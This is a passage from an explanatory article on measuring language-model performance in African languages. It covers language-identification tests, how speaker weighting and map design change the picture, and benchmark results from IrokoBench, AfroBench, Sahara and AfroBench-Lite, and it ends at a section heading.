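Writing systems also affect the scores. A model can recognise Greek, Georgian or Thai from the letters alone, because no other language in the test uses them, and GPT-4 scored 100 on all three. Of AfroLID's 517 languages, 499 use the Latin alphabet, so the model has to tell them apart by their words and spelling. The 581 Latin-script languages that the researchers could score separately averaged 17.64. Across 30 scripts, average F1 tended to be lower for scripts used by more languages (correlation −0.52).

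That correlation means that a high score in Thailand and a low score in Togo partly reflect how easy each language is to identify. It doesn't prove that the alphabet caused the low scores, since most of the Latin-script languages in the test are also small African languages.

### Naming a language is different from understanding it

The researchers warn that skill at identifying a language doesn't necessarily carry over to harder tasks in it. Someone who can't read Korean may still recognise its script. Conversely, if GPT-4 mistook a Nigerian Pidgin sentence for English, it may still have understood most of it, because the two languages share many words.

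GPT-4 identified the language of about 28% of sentences correctly at the hard level and 66% at the easy level, where it had a list of names to choose from. If it had recognized only the same languages at the easy level and guessed the rest from the remaining names, guessing would have added about 10 percentage points, for a total of almost 40%. The list must also have helped GPT-4 use partial information, such as which region or language family a sentence came from.

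Chen and colleagues argue that a model that truly identifies a language should do about as well with or without a list, and they consider the easy results too optimistic. That is reasonable for judging whether GPT-4 could label web text without help. But the easy results are better evidence of whether the model knows a language at all, and a score of zero at the hard level doesn't prove that it knows nothing of the language. Neither level shows whether GPT-4 could hold a useful conversation in the language.

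The researchers also list several limitations of their data. Babel-670 covers less than a tenth of the world's languages. Ethnologue changes over time and sometimes differs from other sources on where people speak a language. Ethnologue also didn't recognise seven of the language codes, including those for Twi and Fante. These languages therefore had only one accepted name each, so GPT-4 would probably have got no credit for calling a Twi sentence "Akan", a common name for the wider language.

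### The comparison with AfroLID

The stronger evidence of weak African language identification in the study doesn't come from the map. Chen and colleagues also gave the same African sentences to AfroLID and to both OpenAI models:

| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AfroLID | 92.90% | 89.04 |
| GPT-4 | 7.72% | 4.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.55% | 0.82 |

This comparison covers only African languages and doesn't use country borders or Ethnologue's locations. The large number of small languages can't explain the gap between the three systems, because all three were tested on the same languages. AfroLID's result shows that most of the sentences contained enough information to identify the language, so GPT-4's failure wasn't due to an impossible task.

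GPT-4 identified languages almost as well as an older tool called CLD2 on the 66 languages in Babel-670 that CLD2 covers, getting 95.45% right compared with CLD2's 96.03%. It fell far behind only when a tool covered many languages with little text. On the 216 Babel-670 languages that Franc covers, GPT-4 got 56.87% right and Franc got 81.05%.

The test favoured AfroLID in several ways. AfroLID chooses only among its 517 African languages, while GPT-4 could name any language in the world. All the systems had to answer with codes, which is normal for a specialised tool but less natural for a chatbot. GPT-3.5 could barely follow the task without an example. Over all 670 languages, a single worked example raised its accuracy with codes from 2.47% to 16.66%, so its result in the table is weak evidence of how well it identifies African languages. The same example raised GPT-4's accuracy only from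 21.47% to 22.10%.

The test sentences also resembled AfroLID's training data, because they came from the collection built to train it. In its original evaluation, AfroLID had an F1 of about 96 on held-out sentences from that collection. It did much worse on tweets. Of 333 tweets it labelled as Hausa, native speakers judged 105 to be Hausa and 18 to be a mixture. Of 16 it labelled as Yoruba, seven were Yoruba and two were Yoruba mixed with English. Adebara and colleagues note that the tool handles only African languages and text in a single language, which limits its use where people mix in English or French.

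Later tests on other datasets confirm that 92.90% overstates how well AfroLID works in general. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues counted only the languages AfroLID covers and found F1 scores of 67.6 to 69.8 on four test sets, and 43.5 on web text in 23 languages. The lowest score is still about nine times GPT-4's 4.79, though the texts and languages are different. Kwon and colleagues found that three general-purpose models newer than GPT-4 also did poorly, with F1 scores of 36 to 47 on 640 African languages, compared with 97.7 for their own specialised tool.

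## How does a map mislead when every language counts the same?

The 2023 map of ChatGPT's language ability coloured each country by an equal-language average, which gives every tested language the same weight. Chen and colleagues list this among the map's limitations, using Canada as an example. This average describes a country's languages, but readers usually take the colour to describe its inhabitants. An average that describes the inhabitants has to weight each language by its number of speakers, which can raise or lower the result by tens of points.

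### From equal weights to speaker weights

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put equal-language and speaker-weighted averages into one framework, which combines a technology's utility in each language with the demand for it. Later studies have adopted this framework.

Utility, u, is a system's performance in a language divided by the best possible performance on the task, so it runs from 0 to 1. For tasks with no clear maximum, Blasi and colleagues instead divide by the highest score in any language.

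Demand, d, is a language's share of the total need for the technology. Nobody can measure this need directly, so they estimate it from the number of speakers, n, raised to a power called tau (τ):

d = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

The global score, M, multiplies each language's demand by its utility and adds up the results:

M = sum of (d × u) over all languages

If τ is 1, a language with 100 times as many speakers gets 100 times the weight, and M is the speaker-weighted average. Any number raised to the power 0 is 1, so if τ is 0, every language gets the same weight and M is the equal-language average. Values in between are compromises; at 0.5, for example, a language with 100 times as many speakers gets ten times the weight.

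M is 0 if nobody benefits from the technology and 1 if it works perfectly in every language. The choice of τ depends on what someone wants to measure, so data can't show which value is right. Blasi and colleagues warn that utility is a simplification. Two people who speak the same language may not benefit equally, and a system that scores twice as high may not be twice as useful.

The choice of τ can greatly change a result. Song, Cui and colleagues (2023) calculated both averages in *GlobalBench*, using results that researchers had submitted for six tasks. For named entity recognition, in which a system marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text, the global score was 0.4489 with speaker weights and 0.0067 with equal weights.

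Nearly all of that difference comes from languages without results, which counted as zero. About 60 of the 6,671 listed languages had data for this task, but those 60 are the first languages of about 59% of the world's people. Dividing each global score by the share of languages or people covered gives an average utility in those languages of about 0.75 under either weighting, so the equal-language score mostly measured how few languages had any data.

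### Errors in both directions

In Chen and colleagues' test, English scored 76.92 and French 56.23. They put the speaker shares in Canada at about 75% and 23%. The two averages for Canada are:

- Equal-language: (76.92 + 56.23) / 2 = 66.6
- Speaker-weighted: (0.75 × 76.92 + 0.23 × 56.23) / 0.98 = 72.1

Dividing by 0.98 leaves out the remaining 2% of people. The equal-language average understates the score for Canadians by 5.5 points because it gives French half the weight, although less than a quarter of the population speaks it. Better weights do not correct the labelling errors that lowered both scores.

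Equal weights can also make a country look better than it is. Here is an invented country with three languages:

| Language | Share of people | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30 |
| B | 18% | 60 |
| C | 2% | 90 |

Suppose a country has three languages, spoken by 80%, 18% and 2% of its people, and a model scores 30, 60 and 90 in them. The average is 60 if every language counts the same, but 0.80 × 30 + 0.18 × 60 + 0.02 × 90 = 36.6 if each language is weighted by its speakers. A map with equal weights would give this country a middling colour, although four out of five people speak a language in which the model does badly. A real country could look like this if a small elite spoke English or French at home and most other people spoke a language with little digital text.

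An intermediate τ gives a result between the two averages. Song and colleagues use 0.4 when they look for poorly supported languages, as a balance between speakers and languages. Applied to the two examples, it gives these averages:

| Country | Equal weights (τ = 0) | τ = 0.4 | Speaker weights (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 66.6 | 69.0 | 72.1 |
| Invented country | 60.0 | 47.0 | 36.6 |

Weighting each language by its number of speakers raises the average when the larger languages score better and lowers it when they score worse. Within African countries, the larger languages often have more text to train on, so a map that counts every language equally will often understate how well models work for most people.

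Recent scores for six Nigerian languages show how large this effect can be. In *Global PIQA*, the best scores were 99% in Hausa and 93% in Yoruba but only 33% to 66% in Urhobo, Isoko, Idoma and Ekpeye, so the average is about 65% if every language counts the same. Hausa and Yoruba have about 95 million first-language speakers between them. Even if the other four languages had a total of 10 million, which is probably too many, and the best model got only 33% in each, the average weighted by speakers would be about 90%.

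### Two maps from the same scores

*Global Readiness of Language Technology for Healthcare* (Mondal, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) presents a world map for each kind of average to show where people could get a working health chatbot in the next pandemic. The scores are out of date because they describe systems from before ChatGPT, but comparing the maps is still useful.

They began with 147 questions about COVID-19, written in English and translated by native speakers into 15 Asian and African languages. Each program they tested had to sort the questions into 14 types, such as symptoms, masks or quarantine. They took the best accuracy that any available system reached in each language and converted it into a readiness score:

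readiness = (accuracy − chance) / (English accuracy − chance)

Random guessing is right one time in 14, or about 7%. English has a readiness of 1, and a language in which the best system does no better than chance has a readiness of 0.

For 11 more languages, the researchers tested systems on machine-translated questions. They fitted a statistical model to all 27 scores and used it to predict readiness in another 116 languages from each language's location and family. They gave every other language a score of zero. Most of the scores behind the maps are therefore predictions, which were off by about 5% on average in the researchers' checks.

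For the main map, the researchers weighted each language by the share of a country's people who speak it natively. For a second map, in the appendix, they weighted all of a country's languages equally. India was "moderately prepared" on the main map but only "ill-prepared" on the second. Hindi had a readiness of 0.95, and about 46% of Indians spoke it natively, so Hindi alone contributed 0.44 to India's speaker-weighted score. With equal weights, it counted no more than any other Indian language on the researchers' list.

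Canada also dropped, because its language list included Punjabi, Italian, Cantonese, Tagalog and others besides English and French. Adding a language that 0.1% of people speak barely changes an average weighted by speakers, but if every language counts equally and a country already has three listed, the new one gets a quarter of the weight.

Even on the main map, which weights languages by their number of speakers, countries in the south and east of Africa were in the lowest of five classes, "extremely ill-prepared". In Zambia, for example, people mainly speak languages such as Bemba and Chewa, which had very little support. Equal weighting therefore does not fully explain the weak support for these countries. The lowest class also included countries in South Asia and Eastern Europe.

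Two of the researchers' choices affected Africa in particular. The first was to score unsupported languages as zero. They justified this with the near-random results in Kikuyu, a large Kenyan language, but zero was somewhat too low even there. The better of the two systems reached about 23% of the English accuracy, which was above 67%, so it answered at least 15% of the Kikuyu questions correctly, about twice what guessing would get. A chatbot with that accuracy would still be useless, so the zeros probably exaggerate real differences between countries.

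The other choice was to treat Arabic as one language. The score for Arabic raised the scores of Egypt, Libya and Sudan, although people there speak varieties that differ from the standard written language and that many systems handle less well. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made those countries' scores too high. If so, it also exaggerated the contrast between northern Africa and the rest of the continent.

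### What speaker weights hide

The main objection to speaker weights is that small communities barely affect the average. The figure of 90% for the six Nigerian languages does not show that the best model does little better than guessing in Ekpeye. If one in 500 speakers used Ekpeye, raising its score from 33% to 99% would add only about 0.1 points to the speaker-weighted average, but 11 points to the equal-language average.

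The choice of weights matters if someone uses the average as a target. A company could reach a high speaker-weighted score for Nigeria without working on Ekpeye, Idoma or Isoko. Equal weights reward work on small languages, but they also make a gain for a few thousand people look as large as one for tens of millions. The choice also affects which languages should come first for investment.

A measure of inequality can show some of what an average hides. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, uses speaker weights because its aim is to measure the benefit to people. It adds the Gini coefficient, which economists often use to measure inequality of income. Song and colleagues use it too. If y₁ to yₙ are the scores of n languages in ascending order, their formula is:

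G = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × (n·y₁ + (n − 1)·y₂ + … + 1·yₙ) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)]

G is 0 if all languages have the same score and close to 1 if only one of many languages has any support. For the invented country's scores of 30, 60 and 90, G is 0.22.

The Gini coefficient also has weaknesses. It counts every language the same, so it ignores how many people speak each one. It also measures only the differences between scores. If the model scored 30 in all three languages, G would fall from 0.22 to 0, even though the model had become worse in two of them. In *GlobalBench*, all the values are above 0.99 because the thousands of languages without data count as zero. These values are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish one task from another.

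Even a well-chosen average can mislead someone who has to pick a model. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of models in many languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average when each question was in the local language, but another model did better in 36 of the 91 languages. Someone building an app in one language should look at the results for that language, whatever weights the overall ranking uses.

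### Who counts as a speaker?

When languages are weighted by number of speakers, the weights depend on whether second-language speakers are included. By Adelani's figures, including them multiplies the number of Swahili speakers by about four to seven and the number of Nigerian Pidgin speakers by about 15.

The choice can matter as much as the choice between equal and speaker weights. Suppose that half of the people who grew up with language A in the invented country also speak language C, in which the model scores 90. There are now three reasonable ways to calculate a speaker-weighted average:

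| How people count | Average |
|---|---|
| Each person counts once, in their first language | 36.6 |
| Each person counts in every language they speak | 51.9 |
| Each person counts once, in the language where the model does best | 60.6 |

The model is the same in every row. The first method underestimates how well it serves people who are comfortable in C. The third overestimates this for people who learned C at school but can't follow medical advice in it, and it treats having to use a second language as no loss. The second method counts multilingual people more than once, so it describes language use better than it describes people.

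People seem to switch languages to get better results from a chatbot. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They compared the share of users who wrote mostly in English with estimates of the share of people in each country who know English. The share of users was generally lower than the estimate in Europe and the Americas, but it was higher in Africa and in Asia and Oceania. African languages hardly appeared in the conversations.

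A first-language average would poorly describe the service these users got, because many of them were using the model in English. But the study included only people who had at least five conversations with Copilot, so it largely misses those who tried Copilot in their own language and gave up. Chatbot users are also probably better educated than the general population, which would raise the share who know English even if nobody switched languages. Daepp and Slaughter describe the estimates of English speakers as noisy, and their data can't show why people chose English.

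For a country such as Zambia, a map should ideally show both a first-language average and a best-language average. The difference between them would indicate how much people depend on English. A figure based on native speakers, like the one Mondal and colleagues used, doesn't reflect that many Zambians can also use English, while a figure calculated as if everyone used English would leave out those who can't.

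### Placing a language in a country

A country map usually gives a language the same score wherever people speak it. Blasi and colleagues compared question-answering results for spoken varieties and found differences within a language. Utility was about 10% lower for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya. Regional varieties of Arabic differed little from each other, but all of them scored below Modern Standard Arabic.

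Newer results for Spanish also vary by country. *INCLUDE-2.0* compares how well models answer questions about a country in Spanish and in English. Using Spanish helped more with questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia than with questions about Spanish-speaking countries on average. The advantage of using the local language therefore depends partly on which country the questions are about, so one figure for Spanish cannot represent every Spanish-speaking country.

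The test questions may also have little to do with the country on the map. *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) introduced a way to check this by matching the names in a dataset to entries in Wikidata, an open database of facts, and using those entries to link each name to countries. A person counts for the countries of their birth, death and citizenship, and an organisation for the country where it is based. Albert Einstein counts for both Germany and the United States.

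In the Swahili part of MasakhaNER, a dataset for named entity recognition in African languages, only about 17% of the names were connected to Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Rwanda, where most Swahili speakers live. The United States, France and China were well represented. In the Dholuo part, more than 80% of the names were connected to Kenya.

A low percentage doesn't necessarily make a dataset bad. Swahili newspapers report on American elections too, and a language tool for their readers has to recognise the names of American politicians. But Faisal and colleagues also found that a country's total economic output predicted its presence in four question-answering datasets better than its population did. Economic output explained 51% to 56% of the variation, while population explained 27% to 40%. Weighting by number of speakers can't correct this bias, because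 it's already in the scores being averaged.

Most datasets can't be matched to the country they represent. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,462 dataset records from the main archive of research on language technology. It counted a record for a country only if the dataset's paper connected the data to that country. The language alone was not enough, because a French dataset might come from France, Senegal or Canada.

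Only 18% of the records clearly named a country. Even with cautious guesses from other evidence, 74% still had no country. Among the French datasets with a clear country, France, Switzerland and Canada accounted for about 63% of the country links. A good score for French may therefore rest on little or no evidence from Senegal or Côte d'Ivoire.

Nwatu and colleagues also record where the institutions that made each dataset are based, which is often not the country the data describes. Nigerian institutions helped produce only about 22% of the 37 datasets about Nigeria for which both locations were known. Egyptian institutions helped produce 11% of the 55 such datasets about Egypt. A map of where researchers make datasets would therefore look very different from a map of the people in them.

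They warn against using their data to rank countries. A country with no records may still have datasets in government archives or on other websites. Papers about datasets in worldwide languages are also especially likely to omit the country. A pale area on their map means only that the archive contains little documented data about a country.

Another approach is to look at where people publish text. Dunn (2020), in *Mapping Languages*, sorted 423 billion words of web text by the country code in each website's address, such as .ca for Canada. This method detects languages outside their traditional homes, including 18 million words of Turkish from Germany. But web text is a poor substitute for speaker numbers. Western Europe had 5.7% of the world's people and about 34% of the words, while the three African regions in the data together had less than 2% of the words. Dunn also had to leave out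 .com and several country codes that companies use for other purposes, including Libya's .ly.

### Land area and colour

A choropleth map, which shades each country by a single value, can mislead even when its values are right, because large countries attract the most attention, however few people live there. Libya covers nearly twice as much land as Nigeria but has only about a thirtieth of its population. If a mapmaker shaded Libya dark because of its Arabic score and Nigeria pale, the larger, dark area would represent far fewer people.

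Weighting each language by its number of speakers within a country changes the country's colour on the map but not its size, so a reader who judges Africa by the total area of each colour is still weighting countries by land area.

A cartogram resizes each region on a map to match a number such as its population. In an example from *Motivating Good Practices for the Creation of Contiguous Area Cartograms* (2020), Vienna takes up 0.5% of an ordinary map of Austria but 21.4% of a population cartogram, which is its share of the country's people. On a world population cartogram, Nigeria would be about 30 times as large as Libya.

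However, cartograms are harder to read. *Effectiveness of Area-to-Value Legends and Grid Lines in Contiguous Area Cartograms* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that compared them with ordinary shaded maps on which circles showed population. People did equally well with both on simple questions but better with the shaded maps on complex ones. *The State of the Art in Cartograms* (2016) notes that this experiment used only one type of cartogram. It also reports tests in which people remembered data better from shading than from distorted areas.

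In *An Evaluation of Visualization Methods for Population Statistics Based on Choropleth Maps*, Besançon, Cooper and colleagues (2020) tested four map designs on 58 people, using unemployment and population data for the departments of France. One design was a pair of ordinary maps, one for unemployment and one for population. The others were a cartogram, a map with raised columns for population, and a map with a rectangle on each department.

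People answered questions about population most accurately with the pair of maps, which was about as good as the cartogram for reading unemployment rates. When they had to combine the two numbers to find the department with the most unemployed people, they were right only about half the time with every design. The cartogram and the columns seemed to help people average over several departments, though the evidence was weak. That task took about 1.4 times as long with the pair of maps. The cartogram was the least popular design, and 23 people ranked it last.

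These results suggest that people shouldn't have to combine scores and populations in their heads. If a map is meant to show how well a model serves people, the mapmaker should calculate and show the speaker-weighted average. A cartogram could help with judgements about whole continents, where people have to average over many countries. French departments are fairly similar in size, so the experiment may understate how much a cartogram helps on a world map.

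Two maps can show the effect of weighting, one with the equal-language average and the other with the speaker-weighted average. If a country has the same colour on both, its result doesn't depend much on the weighting. Countries that change colour need a closer look. The comparison works only if both maps use the same colour scale.

The boundaries between colours can also mislead. Mondal and colleagues set them using Jenks natural breaks, which groups similar values together. Their "ill-prepared" class ran from 0.43 to 0.76, but their "well prepared" class only from 0.86 to 0.92. Two countries scoring 0.44 and 0.75 would therefore have the same colour, while two scoring 0.85 and 0.87 would have different ones. The class names don't show the size of India's drop from "moderately prepared" to "ill-prepared", which could have been anywhere from tiny to 0.43.

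*Equal Area Breaks* (2020) proposes setting the limits between colours so that each covers about the same total area. That prevents one colour from dominating, but it still measures importance by land area. For a map of language support, limits that put about the same number of people in each colour would make more sense.

Any map with one colour per country still hides differences within the country. A chart of individual languages avoids this. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) presents a regularly updated website that tests models in up to 200 languages. Besides a world map, the site has a chart that plots each language's score against its number of speakers. Swahili stands out for its many speakers and low score, while French and German score high with fewer speakers than the largest languages. The tests used only ten questions for each combination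 of model, task and language, so one answer can change a result by ten points. The chart is therefore useful for finding large gaps but not for ranking languages with similar scores.

A chart can also show how many people have a model that works well enough in their language. Mondal and colleagues considered a chatbot unfit for use if its accuracy was below 67%, because it would misunderstand about one in three questions. If we apply the same cut-off to the invented country and count only first languages, the model would be good enough for 2% of people.

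## Which African languages do models handle well, and is the gap closing?

Among the African languages researchers have tested, models usually do best in Swahili and worst in languages such as Ewe and Wolof. Scores have risen over the last few generations of models. By early 2026, the best closed models answered everyday multiple-choice questions almost as well in about a dozen African languages as in European languages. Larger gaps remain in mathematics, writing and speech, and most African languages have no test that could measure progress.

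### The same questions in 17 languages

For *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) hired professional translators to put parts of three existing English tests into African languages:

- The inference test, on whether one sentence follows from another, has 600 pairs of sentences and three possible answers, so guessing would get 33%.
- The knowledge test has 500 questions with four options each, on elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and global facts.
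- The mathematics test has 250 word problems from primary school. There are no options, and only the exact number counts as correct.

The researchers tested ten open and six closed models with five versions of the instructions and reported each model's best result. GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, had the highest average. These are its scores in percent:

| Language | Inference | Knowledge | Mathematics |
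|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.2 | 87.4 | 84.0 |
| French | 82.3 | 83.2 | 68.8 |
| Swahili | 71.5 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Hausa | 75.2 | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Sesotho | 71.8 | 67.4 | 60.8 |
| Shona | 71.3 | 67.6 | 58.4 |
| Xhosa | 72.0 | 70.2 | 52.4 |
| Oromo | 71.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| Igbo | 68.2 | 67.2 | 57.6 |
| Zulu | 67.5 | 68.2 | 57.2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 68.0 | 64.2 | 60.4 |
| Amharic | 71.8 | 59.8 | 57.6 |
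| Yoruba | 64.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| Luganda | 69.8 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| Lingala | 32.7 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Twi | 55.8 | 43.2 | 31.2 |
| Wolof | 52.7 | 37.8 | 28.0 |
| Ewe | 45.0 | 33.6 | 8.8 |
| Average of the 16 African languages | 64.3 | 60.0 | 52.6 |

The 17th language, Vai, has its own script and is spoken mainly in Liberia. It appears only in the mathematics test, and the averages exclude it.

GPT-4o solved more of the mathematics problems in Swahili than in French, but fewer than one in ten in Ewe, which is spoken in Ghana and Togo. The languages from Sesotho to Yoruba have similar scores. Their exact order means little, because with 250 problems a score near 60% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

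Adelani and colleagues single out Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof as the weakest languages and note that each has less than 50 million characters of web text. Ewe, Twi and Wolof are far behind on all three tests. In Luganda, a major language of Uganda, GPT-4o scored above its African average on inference and only moderately below it on the other two tests.

The Lingala inference score probably reflects a fault in the data, possibly an answer key that doesn't match the sentences. All five models with published results for each language scored between 32% and 34% in Lingala, which is what guessing would get. One of the five, a smaller model pretrained on text that included Lingala and then trained on the task with 400,000 English examples, scored 58% in Ewe but 33% in Lingala. Translating the Lingala sentences into English didn't help any of the models. On the other tests, GPT-4o did about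 as well in Lingala as in the average African language. Without Lingala, its average for inference rises from 64.3 to 66.4.

On the knowledge test, GPT-4o answered 98% of the microeconomics questions correctly in English but averaged 54% on the same questions in African languages. In elementary mathematics the drop was much smaller, from 88% to 75%. GPT-4o evidently had the economics knowledge but often failed to apply it in an African language. Some of the drop may come from the wording of the translated questions. Many African schools and universities teach technical subjects only in English or French, so a translator may have to borrow or invent terms that even an economist who speaks Yoruba has never seen.

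### Does it help to translate the question into English?

Adelani and colleagues also ran a translate-test, in which a program called NLLB-200 translated every question into English before the model saw it. These are the averages over the three tests:

| Model | Questions in African languages | Questions translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 49.1 |
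| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude Opus | 42.3 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.0 | 46.5 |
| Command-R | 25.6 | 45.4 |

These models' averages range from about 26 to 59 on the original questions, but after translation they all lie between 45 and 51, probably because the translator's mistakes limit how well even a very good model can score. Translation helps a model that understands the language less well than the translator does and hurts one that understands it better. Even in French, GPT-4o's score on the knowledge test fell from 83% to 76% after translation.

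The same pattern appears within GPT-4o's results. Translating the questions lowered its mathematics score in Swahili from 79% to 68%. In Ewe, where it could do little unaided, translation raised the score from 9% to 24%. In Wolof, GPT-4o did worse with translated questions, probably because NLLB-200 is also poor in Wolof.

Translating first was usually worthwhile for someone building on an open model of that generation. The test did not measure translating the answer back, which a user would still need. A newer translator would also change the comparison.

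### More languages and more tasks

Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023), in *AfroBench*, a benchmark they greatly expanded in 2025, combine 22 datasets into 15 tasks in 64 African languages. They compared general-purpose language models with smaller models that other researchers or they themselves had trained for a single task, using labelled examples. Some of the results, with higher scores better:

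| Task | Model trained for the task | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants, such as freezing a bank account | 93.7 | 74.0 | 33.0 |
| Finding names in a text | 84.6 | 40.7 | 50.8 |
| Restoring missing accents and tone marks | 79.4 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 74.4 | 74.8 | 62.4 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 72.1 | 68.0 | 63.4 |
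| Easy science questions | None | 85.7 | 56.3 |
| School and general knowledge | None | 60.4 | 40.5 |
| Mathematics problems | None | 49.8 | 27.0 |

GPT-4o's biggest leads over Gemma are in knowledge, mathematics and recognising requests. It has no lead on tasks that depend on details of the text, such as names and tone marks. On tasks that had training data, the smaller models scored an average of about 12 points higher than the best general-purpose models. A bank sorting customer messages in Hausa might therefore have done better with its own small model than with GPT-4o, if it could get enough labelled messages.

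The benchmark includes 64 languages, but about 60% of them appear in fewer than five of its datasets, so a language's average score can depend on one or two tasks.

Sahara, the benchmark by Adebara and colleagues, covers 16 tasks. The best of 13 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 38.9, and GPT-4o averaged 36.9. These averages combine percentages of right answers with translation and summary scores, which are usually much lower, so they aren't the share of answers the models got right. On reading comprehension, for instance, Claude got 85% right and GPT-4o 79%.

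Scores also depend heavily on how researchers run a test. Sahara includes IrokoBench's mathematics problems, but GPT-4o solved only 17% of them in Sahara, compared with 53% in IrokoBench. It did better on the knowledge questions in Sahara, scoring 70% compared with 60%. Sahara used a random sample of questions and different instructions, but differences this large are a good reason to compare models only within one benchmark.

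### Why writing is harder than understanding

In Sahara, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations into English averaged about 19 on BLEU, which scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 based on the sequences of whole words it shares with a human one. Its translations into African languages averaged about 9 from English and 11 from French. Part of this difference comes from BLEU itself, because matching whole words lowers scores for languages that put a lot of meaning into one word. On AfroBench, which uses chrF++ instead, GPT-4o scored 40.7 when translating out of African languages and 35.1 when translating into them.

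A model can often understand a sentence from only some of its words. If it recognises the Hausa words for "doctor" and "medicine", it can sort the text under health without following the grammar. When it translates Hausa into English, it may have to guess at some of the Hausa, but it is writing in the language it was trained on most. When it writes Hausa, it has to choose the right word, form and spelling every time, and each mistake becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next word.

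Swahili grammar shows the difference between reading a language and writing it. "The good book has fallen" is *kitabu kizuri kimeanguka*, and "the good books have fallen" is *vitabu vizuri vimeanguka*. The beginnings of all three words have to match. A reader who misses one still gets the meaning from the others, but any Swahili speaker would notice if a writer got one wrong.

Azime and colleagues found another sign of this difference when they prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used software to identify the language of its replies. It reliably replied in Swahili, but when prompted in Fon, Tigrinya, Bambara or Oromo, it often switched to English or refused. They treat this as a sign that the model didn't understand the prompts. In Oromo that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o scored 71% on inference and 61% on mathematics in IrokoBench. It probably understood much more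 Oromo than it was able or inclined to write. The software may also have misidentified the language of some replies.

Amharic has a similar split. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted Amharic texts by topic almost as well as English ones, but it scored much lower on translation into Amharic than into Swahili. Azime and colleagues suspect that the model breaks Amharic script into tokens badly. The score may also understate the quality of the translations, because Amharic script uses few characters per word, as Chinese and Japanese scripts do.

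### Is the gap closing?

The best record of change over time is AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version of AfroBench with seven tasks in 14 African languages. Azime and colleagues report its results for newer models alongside some older ones. The published averages need some care because several English scores are implausibly low.

Llama 4 scored 97.6% on English mathematics but only 25.0% on English reading comprehension, which is what random guessing would score, and 11.2% on English knowledge questions, which is far worse than guessing. Most likely, Llama 4 gave its answers in a form the scoring program didn't recognise. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also seem to be affected. GPT-4.1 scored 71.4% on the English knowledge questions, compared with 88.0% for the older GPT-4o. Gemini scored 56.8% on reading comprehension in African languages, but Beyene and colleagues measured 77.0% for the same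 model on the same test in a larger set of African languages.

The table gives averages both for all seven tasks and without reading comprehension and knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Flash's seven-task English average was recalculated from the task scores because the published figure of 79.7 doesn't match them.

| Model | English, 7 tasks | African, 7 tasks | Gap | English, 5 tasks | African, 5 tasks | Gap |
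|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 | 30.4 | 65.2 | 38.3 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 | 79.0 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 | 77.8 | 52.2 | 25.5 |
| Llama 4 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 11.7 | 78.7 | 61.6 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 | 84.0 | 64.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.6 | 66.5 | 15.1 | 85.5 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 | 84.7 | 65.7 | 19.0 |
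| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 84.3 | 68.8 | 15.5 |

Averaged over all seven tasks, GPT-4.1 scores only one point higher than GPT-4o in African languages, and the gap with English narrowed mostly because its English scores fell. Without the two doubtful tasks, GPT-4.1's average is three points higher than GPT-4o's in African languages and almost the same in English. Gemini improved by almost six points in African languages and by less than two in English. The gap closed somewhat between 2024 and 2025, by about four points for each company.

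Google's open models improved faster from a lower starting point. The fairest comparison is between Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, which are the same size. The average score for African languages rose by about nine points, while the English average fell by one. The smaller Gemma 2 9B is a poor baseline because it scored only 36% at recognising requests in English, compared with 84% for Gemma 2 27B.

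Progress also depends on the task. GPT-4.1 scored 87.8% in English and 84.4% in African languages at recognising requests. The gap was five points in topic classification, but still 21 points in inference and more than 22 in mathematics. GPT-4.1 can often work out what a Zulu speaker is asking for, but it is much less reliable when the answer takes several steps of reasoning.

A newer model did better on harder questions. In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran two of the IrokoBench tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. It scored 94.0% in English and 83.5% in African languages on the knowledge test, and 89.7% and 76.3% on the inference test. The African figures probably cover the ten languages that the two benchmarks share, in which GPT-4o had averaged about 61% on knowledge and 68% on inference. The gap to English on knowledge was 26 points for GPT-4o and less than 11 for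 Gemini, and on inference it was 21 and 13.

Some of this improvement may not be real, because newer models may have seen the test questions in training. IrokoBench has been public since 2024, and its English originals have been public for longer. Ojo and colleagues warn that companies disclose too little about their training data for anyone to check.

### What is known about the models of 2026

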